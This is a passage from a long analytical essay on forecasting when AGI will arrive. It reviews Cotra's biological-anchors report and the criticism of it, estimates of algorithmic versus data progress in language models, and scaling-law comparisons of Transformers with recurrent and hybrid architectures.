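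The steady relationship between compute and ability is a good reason to prefer operations to watts. It is also why the story about the ships doesn't apply, since bigger ships never got any closer to space. It is a weaker reason to trust a particular number, because it shows that more compute helps but not how much a machine would need to match a person. Karnofsky needs less precision, because he uses the anchors only to bound the date.

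Yudkowsky's objection to the algorithms term is harder to answer. If algorithmic progress only halves the compute required every two or three years, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds this absurd, and it does seem very unlikely. Sometimes a new method does things the old one could not do at any realistic scale, and a steady halving time doesn't account for that.

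He was less convincing about what would happen next. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off slightly beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have since gone well past GPT-4, but developers also changed how they train them, so this progress can't be credited to scaling alone.

Yudkowsky also accuses Cotra of following Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Her 2020 forecast put it 32 years away. But a reader fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it matched the rule poorly unless he excluded predictions later than 2100. The coincidence would show at most that forecasters prefer comfortably distant dates, and thirty years could still have been a correct estimate in 2020.

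### What Moravec predicted

Much of the case against biological estimates rests on the claim that Moravec has already been wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, but several readers objected that the real Moravec never made that prediction.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Cotra on her report, traced the claim to a sentence about hardware in Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec thought a humanlike machine needed ten trillion operations a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Another reader cited the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. Overall, Christiano read Moravec as expecting the big effects of AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

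The imaginary Moravec is also more confident than the real one. He allows a seven-year margin for a hundredfold error. In the real Moravec's book, a thousandfold error moves the date by 20 years, so a hundredfold error would move it by about 13.

Yudkowsky noted that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, when he wrote the article that some of his defenders were citing. But the 40-year heading comes from the 1988 book, so Yudkowsky's critics seem to be right that the forecast was for 2028. If so, it isn't yet a failure of the method. But Yudkowsky's broader point doesn't depend on the date. By 2020, a $10,000 chip was ten times as fast as the computer Moravec thought a humanlike mind would need, and still nobody knew how to run such a mind on it.

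### The forecast six years later

Writing in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander revisited Cotra's report and concluded that most of its disputed premises had held up. He wrote that AI had improved largely because companies built giant data centres, as she expected, and that her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Effective compute had also proved a workable measure of progress, and no new paradigm had made it useless.

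Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was badly wrong. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate that Alexander uses is 200%, a tripling. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then assumed slower progress than they had found because transformative AI seemed a harder target than a narrow benchmark. Alexander thinks this was backwards, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on the old image task, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had admitted that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other major part of the model.

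In 2025, John Crox published a report card comparing Cotra's forecast with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions, like those of a later model by Tom Davidson, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch's figures imply 10.7-fold. Some of the difference is due to longer training runs, which both forecasters had left out.

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range is 10³³, so effective compute has to grow about three billion times. That takes roughly 17 years if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and just over nine if it grows 10.7-fold. If algorithmic progress alone triples effective compute each year and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, it takes a little over ten. All three figures assume constant growth, which Cotra did not expect, but they support Alexander's view that the assumption about algorithmic progress caused most of the error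 in Cotra's forecast.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030. Davidson's model also includes AI speeding up AI research, so the 2030 date is not a corrected version of Cotra's 2052. But Alexander says that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to what people expected in 2026.

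He is less critical of the anchors themselves. By early 2026, AI models could do many tasks that take people hours, so it was no longer plausible that AGI would appear at a horizon of seconds. He also doubts that AGI requires a horizon of years. But the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and he says keeping only the middle one would barely change the forecast. He admits this might have been luck.

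A published reply to the review is much harsher. Its author accepts that rough estimates often work when each step is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such steps typically leave a total error of about a factor of five. But if one step has no real connection to the answer, averaging it with others doesn't help, and the author thinks the worms should have been a warning. If an average is sensible only because two absurd estimates cancel, that is a reason to doubt the process that produced the other estimates.

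The reply also argues that Yudkowsky's paradigm shift did happen, in a small way, when developers learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Alexander treats this as a kink in the trend, too small to explain a twenty-year error. A commenter on the reply mostly agrees with Alexander, because the extra computing has to be paid for at every use and can soon cost more than hiring a person. The reply is right that ability no longer depends on training compute alone, but longer thinking still turns compute into ability, so it fits the general idea behind Cotra's model better than it fits a sudden change of paradigm.

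The reply's verdict that Yudkowsky's forecast was right and Cotra's was wrong is premature, since AGI has not arrived and 2052 is a long way off. Alexander, too, is comparing Cotra's date with other people's expectations. Researchers can check the growth rates against Epoch's data, but nobody can test the 10³³ requirement until someone builds AGI or runs out of affordable ways to try. A thousandfold error in that requirement would move the date by about three years if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, but by fifteen years if growth slows to tenfold every five years.

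## How much past progress came from better algorithms

Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress explains most of the gap between her forecast and what people now expect, but there is no agreed figure to replace it. According to Epoch AI, estimates of how much the compute needed for a given ability falls each year range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300, including error bars. The cause of the fall is just as uncertain. Developers may have found a steady supply of new ideas, made one big change that helps more as compute grows, or collected better text to train on. Any of these would reduce the compute needed, but they have different implications for which approach reaches AGI first.

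### Matching an old result with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, which set off the boom in image recognition in 2012. In their test, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures. They trained these later networks, mostly from publicly available code, and counted the operations each one used to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed one forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same computation about 11 times cheaper over that period.

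The figure depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training compute grew 300,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 25 for algorithms. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms supplied about a fifth of the growth (1.4 of 6.9 orders of magnitude).

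In 2024 Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models, but used the published results of hundreds of models instead of retraining them. They fitted a scaling law in which the same number of parameters and amount of text count for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months and fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Algorithms therefore added more than four orders of magnitude to effective compute and larger training runs added about seven, so algorithms contributed nearly 40% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

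The fit assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on the date. If an architecture from 2017 became more valuable every year because training runs were growing, the fit would count the extra value as a series of new ideas. This makes it weaker evidence than it looks that ideas matter almost as much as hardware.

### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues used ablation experiments to try to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular improvements. They took a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

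The largest gain, 1.87, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Replacing an older form of gradient descent with the AdamW optimiser gave a gain of 1.67, rotary embeddings gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The team also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it against alternatives.

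Even these modest gains don't multiply when combined. When the team replaced four parts at once, the model needed only 1.33 times the compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. Going back to an LSTM took 7.9 times the compute, compared with 21.7 times by the same calculation.

Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model suit one another. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, so testing old engines this way would exaggerate how much engines had improved. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will probably overstate algorithmic progress for the same reason.

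The 22,000-fold gain is now harder to explain, since everything the team tested accounts for only a factor of 7.9 in a small model. The team didn't test mixture of experts, but estimates from other papers that it adds about another factor of two, bringing the total to about 16.

### Why the gain can grow with compute

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each family. Suppose the removable loss of an old method falls with compute as

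L − E = aC^(−α)

and that of a new method as

L − E = bC^(−β)

Here a and b are constants, and E is the same for both. Train a model with the old method and compute C. The new method matches it with a different amount of compute, C′, at which the two losses are equal:

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, so

f(C) = k · C^(1−α/β), with k = (a/b)^(1/β)

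If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is k at every scale. A laboratory can then measure the gain on a small model and rely on it for a large one. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with compute for as long as both curves hold. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks, and a method that helps small models will eventually harm large ones. In the earlier invented example, the exponents were 0.05 and 0.06, so the power is 1/6 and a millionfold increase in compute raised the gain from 1 to 10.

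Gundlach and colleagues found a scaling exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power of about 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A Transformer with the older parts put back had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The later improvements therefore mostly shifted the scaling curve, while the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer made it steeper.

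The gain can also be calculated by starting from the Transformer's compute and finding how much an LSTM would need to match it. The curves are the same, but the exponent becomes β/α − 1, or about 0.39, so the gain grows faster with the Transformer's compute than with the LSTM's. The paper's extrapolated figures appear to use this convention.

At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. Near the top of the tested range, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves gives a gap of about 77 times at the compute typical of leading models in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and 352 times at the compute typical of 2023. By this extrapolation, training larger Transformers was enough to widen the gap from 77 to 352 times, without any improvement to the architecture.

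### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends strongly on scale, a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In their 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model in their paper.

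The team calculated the benefit of the correction from published formulas and ran no new experiments on it. The two rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the newer one performs better above that. Developers therefore lost little by following the wrong rule until their training runs became very large, which may be why they took two years to notice the error.

Together, the changes give a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers that still followed the 2020 rule contributes the largest factor, 352. The smaller changes contribute a factor of 1.33 and mixture of experts about 2, which leaves roughly 3.6 for the Chinchilla correction. The two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, make up 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues gave the total as 6,930 in the first version of the paper,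 and still do in their conference abstract.

The 22,000 from Ho and colleagues is about 6.5 times the reconstruction's figure. Better tokenisers and many small changes could account for some of the gap, or 22,000 could be too high.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the same improvements give a factor of only 16, assuming mixture of experts helps equally at that size. So only about 1.2 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude gained by 2023 were available at that scale. The other 2.3 required both the new methods and the larger training runs. Neither an LSTM with 2023's compute nor a Transformer with 2012's would have achieved them. The share of progress that came from algorithms therefore depends on whether those 2.3 orders count as algorithms or compute.

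This counts against a simple version of the compute view, since the field needed a particular architecture to make good use of its hardware. It counts almost as much against a simple version of the architecture view, because in the five or six years after the Transformer, the network changes the team tested helped very little, and most of the measured improvement came from making Transformers bigger.

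### Progress compared with what?

A measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline method. Suppose developers invent nothing new, but training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. On their fitted exponents, the Transformer's gain over an LSTM still grows by about 75% a year, so someone who uses the LSTM as the baseline will report rapid algorithmic progress indefinitely. If the baseline is instead the ordinary Transformer, and we assume that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain, the same series of models shows no progress after the first year.

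Both measurements are correct, but only the second helps a company predict whether next year's model will be cheaper to train than this year's. The company already uses Transformers, so their growing advantage over LSTMs saves it nothing. Past rates measured against an old baseline are therefore weak evidence of how much further today's methods will improve.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much the distinction matters, using the higher figures from the paper's first version. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. With training compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the change to the Transformer, so smaller discoveries since then raised efficiency much more slowly.

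However, the gain from mixture of experts may depend on scale. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both papers find that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, Gundlach and colleagues have understated the share of progress that depends on scale.

Scale dependence also affects how easily researchers can recognise a good idea. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, a badly built first version might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at current scales, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. Researchers would easily notice either gain. This supports the third view, provided the inventors can afford a large test.

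### How far the curves reach

Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to very small models. The largest Transformers had about 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 total depends on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that size to check.

A small error in an exponent grows quickly over that distance. When the team made the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress under every variation they tried, which makes that conclusion much safer than the figure of 3,360.

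The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM's curve might be steeper, which would reduce the gap.

Another weak point is the compute assumed for 2023, roughly 10²² FLOP, which follows the trend for notable models. GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same curves would give a considerably larger gain at that scale, but they would have to be extrapolated even further.

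In an objection described by Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argues that the older estimate of 22,000 could have a different problem, selection bias, because developers working in the same year don't all have equally good methods. If two companies release equally good models, but one used ten times the compute because its methods were worse, a fit that assumes both had the same methods will show almost no benefit from the extra compute. The next year's improvement will then look equivalent to a vast amount of compute, so the fit will overstate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit will understate it.

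Whitfill's analysis suggests that the true rate of algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower, which would lengthen the eight-month halving time to six years. Nearly all past progress would then be due to compute. The evidence for a correction that large is weak, but Anson Ho, whose own estimate would be affected, calls the objection potentially devastating.

### Better data

None of these experiments measured the effect of better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data was the main cause of recent improvement. His clearest example compares two openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. He writes that their architectures and training methods are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast numbers of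 artificial problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

Millidge compares this to coaching. A child who has prepared for an exam for years will beat an equally bright child who has never seen one, although the second child may know many things the exam doesn't cover. He also points to spending on training data written or checked by people. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he believes came from the large AI companies.

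This account and that of Gundlach and colleagues, who leave at most a modest factor unexplained, could both be right because they describe different quantities. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of ordinary text, whereas Millidge is talking about benchmarks. Practice on a million mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's score on a mathematics test while doing nothing for its predictions about web pages. One of Gundlach's co-authors made a similar point in reply to Millidge's readers, adding that the leftover factor is not an estimate of what data contributed.

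Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, reports such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The earliest collection consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest is a carefully filtered selection from the whole web. The experimenters trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

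At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. The experiment starts after the Transformer's invention, so it doesn't compare data with the largest known improvement in architecture. But it suggests that among people already building Transformers, those who worked on data achieved more.

The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their figures cast some doubt on this. If the gains were fully independent, 12 times and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44 times. Improving both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The experimenters base their claim on benchmark scores, where the effects of data and recipe roughly add up, but that doesn't guarantee that the compute-equivalent gains multiply.

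The result may also not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from seeing only the best text, whereas a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering becomes harmful with enough compute. The experiment may also understate the benefit of better recipes. Many of the improvements keep very large training runs stable or fit them into memory, so they would show little or no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

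If data is the main cause, past progress is weaker evidence in the debate over compute and architecture than either side assumes. Better text and problem sets give language models an advantage that a system learning from its own experience might not share. Much of the gain in the experiment came from selecting the best parts of existing web pages, which developers can't repeat indefinitely. They can generate new problems or pay experts to write them, but the experiment did not test how well that works.

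Millidge became more inclined to expect AGI later. He reasons that if companies have to pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, the models probably lack some essential ability to learn. One reader replied that a company could keep adding skills this way until it had automated most jobs, whether or not anyone called the result AGI. In that case, a new architecture that is better in principle might still arrive after the current approach had automated most jobs.

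### What made GPT-2 cheap

Byrnes tries to separate these causes in a single case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and takes three hours to train on eight H100s. That costs $73, so the price has fallen by a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests the following split:

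| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the calculation to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes did not measure them separately and offers them as a plausible division. He also says he has never trained a language model. Still, the split is consistent with the experiment on recipes and data, which found a somewhat larger gain from data and a somewhat smaller one from recipes. Software made training 100 times cheaper, but the learning algorithm contributed only a factor of 5 to that, or about 26% a year.

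GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the comparison can't show how much a modern method would save at the scale of GPT-4. The comparison also starts from a Transformer. Byrnes accepts that the Transformer made a huge difference, one that grows with scale. He claims that all other advances in learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, have together added less than a factor of 10.

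Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and efficiency were improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, the improvement over seven years would be a factor of 16,000, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects Amodei's figure includes some double counting, because the software that keeps a growing number of chips busy already shows up as growth in compute. Some commenters thought Amodei meant only the current rate, but Byrnes doubts this resolves the disagreement.

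If Byrnes is right, progress in language models came from one very important architecture, followed by modest refinements and a lot of work on data. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do. If so, the next architecture would matter more than years of improvement to this one. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show how long the next architecture will take to find.

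### Much faster recent estimates

The much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who used models released between 2023 and 2025. The researcher chose a score on a combined index of benchmarks, found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast the required compute fell. The method is simple, but the results are very noisy, with yearly factors ranging from 2 to about 30,000 depending on the score chosen. The median is 16, and 60 is a weighted average across scores.

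This measures catching up, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Once a large model exists, a smaller one can learn from its answers. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers trained them for those tests, and many use more compute on each answer. A factor of 60 is therefore better evidence of how soon competitors could copy the first AGI than of how soon anyone could build it.

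In February 2026, Ho guessed in Epoch AI's newsletter that better software now cuts the compute requirement about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Unlike his 2024 estimate, this one covers all training, including the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his answer might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly factor |
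|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Compute to reach a given loss | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Gain over an LSTM as compute grows | 2.1 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | Compute to match easy benchmark scores, in small models | 1.6 |
| MIRI researcher | 2023–2025 | Compute to catch up with existing models | 16–60 |
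| Ho's later guess | 2026 | All training compute | 10 (2–50) |

Ho finds his own figure hard to reconcile with actual models. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient. The differences in architecture are nowhere near enough to explain that gain. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both played a large part, but isn't sure that even together they are enough. Another comparison suggests a smaller gain. One of OpenAI's small open models, gpt-oss-20b, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with about the same training compute, which implies a yearly gain of only 2- to 5-fold.

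The two explanations lead to different expectations if training runs stop growing. Gains from running Transformers at ever larger scale would stop too, and developers would have to find something new. Gains from data could continue as long as developers can keep producing better data. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by data than by scale. Reinforcement learning could also have contributed, but public figures on the compute companies use for it are too scarce to show how much.

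## Whether another approach could overtake scaled Transformers

A new architecture's advantage over the Transformer could be fixed, such as needing half the compute at every scale, or it could grow with the size of the training run, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. A fixed advantage matters much less in a race. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, a company whose method halves the compute requirement is less than six months ahead of an equally well-funded competitor without it.

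Whole brain emulation and neuromorphic AI have no scaling curve to extrapolate. Their prospects depend on progress in scanning and neuroscience as well as in computing.

### Recurrent networks and hybrids

Most current rivals, such as xLSTM (a redesigned LSTM) and state-space models like Mamba, return to the LSTM's basic idea of a running memory of fixed size, but they update the memory in a way that lets many chips train the network at once. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas attention's grows with the square of the length. Because a fixed-size memory cannot hold everything, these networks are worse than Transformers at copying or recalling exact passages. Hybrid models therefore combine recurrent layers with attention layers.

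Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. It keeps its memory in a table of numbers, S, and updates it at each token t by the rule

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

k_t is a key, which works like a label, v_t is the information to store under it, and I is the identity matrix. α_t sets how much of the old memory to keep, and β_t sets how strongly to change whatever is already stored under that key. Both lie between 0 and 1. The rule is linear in S, so a computer can combine many updates in parallel. When β_t is close to 1, the layer can flip the sign of a stored value. This lets it track whether something has happened an odd or even number of times, a kind of changing state that Transformers cannot track reliably.

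The team took Olmo 3, an open Transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and put Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers. They changed little else and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens. The resulting model reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens.

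The benchmark results are more mixed. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). The code result fits poorly with the team's theory, in which hybrids can solve formal problems related to running code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. After further training on selected material, the hybrid was ahead in every area, but only barely on code.

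To see how the advantage changes with scale, the team also trained three architectures at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of text for each. They fitted the usual scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to each architecture. If a developer always divides compute between parameters and text in the best way, the removable loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). The fitted exponents, with this combined exponent worked out from them, are:

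| Architecture | α (parameters) | β (text) | Combined exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

Taken literally, the Transformer has the steepest curve. But the uncertainties are large, and the team could not distinguish the exponents statistically. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for all three architectures and refitted the other constants. This time there was a clear difference in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. A gap of 12% sounds small, but with such a low exponent it is worth a lot of text:

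(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

A hybrid would need about 1.8 times less text to bring that part of the loss down to the same level.

Merrill and colleagues' projection that the hybrid's compute savings will grow with scale is doubtful. The Transformer has the slightly higher combined exponent, so the savings can keep growing only if the hybrid has a lower fitted E. But E is supposed to be a property of the text, the same for every model. At 10²² FLOP, the confidence interval for the difference in loss includes zero. The large training run is better evidence that hybrids are more efficient, but a run at one size can't show whether their advantage grows.

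Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, make a stronger claim for xLSTM, a network with no attention. They trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM models had a lower loss at every level of compute. When the team plotted loss against model size for the best models at each compute budget, both architectures fell close to a single line. An xLSTM model seems to be about as good as a Transformer with the same number of parameters, but it needs less compute, so a larger one can be trained on the same compute budget.

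The saving grows with the length of the text. With 16,000 tokens of input, an xLSTM model took 30–50% less time to produce its first token than a Transformer of the same size. This could matter a great deal for systems that reason at length or read whole books. However, the researchers compared their own architecture with a fairly old Transformer design and trained both with settings derived from an earlier xLSTM model. Settings tuned for the Transformer might have narrowed the gap.

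*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a similar result for Mamba. A Transformer with a billion parameters needs about 18% more operations than a comparable Mamba model to process a text of 8,000 tokens. Hybrids of the two, with up to 3 billion parameters, were up to 2.9% more accurate than pure Transformers or pure Mamba models for the same compute.

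*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls hybrids a mainstream choice and uses the design of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention, as one of its two standard baselines. The other is the Olmo 3 design, which uses attention throughout but limits most layers to nearby tokens. The team tuned each design separately and trained both on the same data. The Qwen3.5 design reached a loss of 2.542 with 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Interpolating between the two largest Olmo 3 runs suggests that Olmo 3 would need about 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same loss, or about 1.3 times as much. This estimate is rough, since it uses only three runs, but it is close to the result from Olmo Hybrid.

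### Improving the Transformer instead

Developers can get gains of this size without giving up the Transformer. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) changes how a Transformer passes information between its layers and reports an average gain of 1.58 over four model sizes. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts Transformer with a new sparse architecture, which uses only part of the network for each token. The gain is between 1.13 and 1.29, with no trend over four scales, and the two exponents agree to three digits.

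The best evidence that a design change can steepen the scaling curve comes from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026). They start training with a relatively shallow Transformer, copy its middle layers partway through, and then train the deeper network to the end. The extra depth may be wasted early in training, when networks tend to learn simple patterns. The gain over an ordinary Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰. The fitted curve also predicted the result of a run with eight times more compute than any run used to fit it, where the gain was about 1.8.

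This contradicts the common belief that architecture affects only the constants in a scaling law. But the effect is small. The gain grew by about 9% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubled. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to about eight months of growth in compute at 4.2-fold per year.

They also report that their largest model matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, using about 20 times less compute. They call the figure indicative, since the two models learned from different data and the GPT-3 score is an estimate. Most of the gap must come from other improvements since 2020, because an ordinary Transformer trained by the same team needed only 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

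| Design | Compared with | Compute-equivalent gain | Change with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | Olmo 3 | 1.5 | Unknown (one size) |
| Qwen3.5 design (Wang and colleagues) | Olmo 3 design | About 1.3 | Unknown (three runs) |
| *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* | Mixture-of-experts Transformer | 1.13–1.29 | None |
| *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* | Ordinary Transformer | 1.58 | Average of four sizes |
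| Growing the model during training (Chen and colleagues) | Ordinary Transformer | 1.30–1.55 | Grows slowly |

A developer who adopted all of these would probably gain much less than the product of the separate figures, because improvements tend to overlap. None of them would let an outsider overtake the large companies, because those companies can read the same papers and several already train hybrids.

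When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified networks with the settings that suited an ordinary Transformer, the improvement in its exponent disappeared. A quick test of any new architecture could therefore miss its main advantage. A thorough test is expensive. Wang and colleagues used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to find good settings for one billion-parameter model, roughly eleven times the compute needed to train it once. At 2025 prices, that search would cost around $10,000, which a university group could pay for one idea but not for hundreds. The cost rises steeply for larger models, so compute partly determines which architectures are tested thoroughly.

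### Whether similar results mean a shared limit

Networks that process text in quite different ways end up within about a factor of two of one another. People who think compute determines when AGI arrives can take this as a sign that a given amount of compute now yields about the same ability whatever the architecture.

A theory by Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, would explain the pattern. They argue that the exponents follow from a few general features of language models, and that most changes in architecture or data affect only the constants. Their argument runs as follows:

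1. A language model turns its scores for each possible next token into probabilities with a function called softmax. When one token is nearly certain, the error shrinks very slowly, as training time to the power −1/3. With enough fresh text, the amount of text D can stand in for training time.
2. A model represents many more features than it has room for, so they interfere with each other. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the width of the network.
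3. The layers mostly make similar small corrections, which average out one another's mistakes. This error is inversely proportional to the number of layers.
4. The number of parameters N is proportional to width² × depth. In the best shape, width and depth grow together, so the errors from steps 2 and 3 fall as N to the power −1/3.
5. Compute is proportional to N × D, and the best split increases both equally, as the square root of compute. The removable loss therefore falls as compute to the power −1/6.

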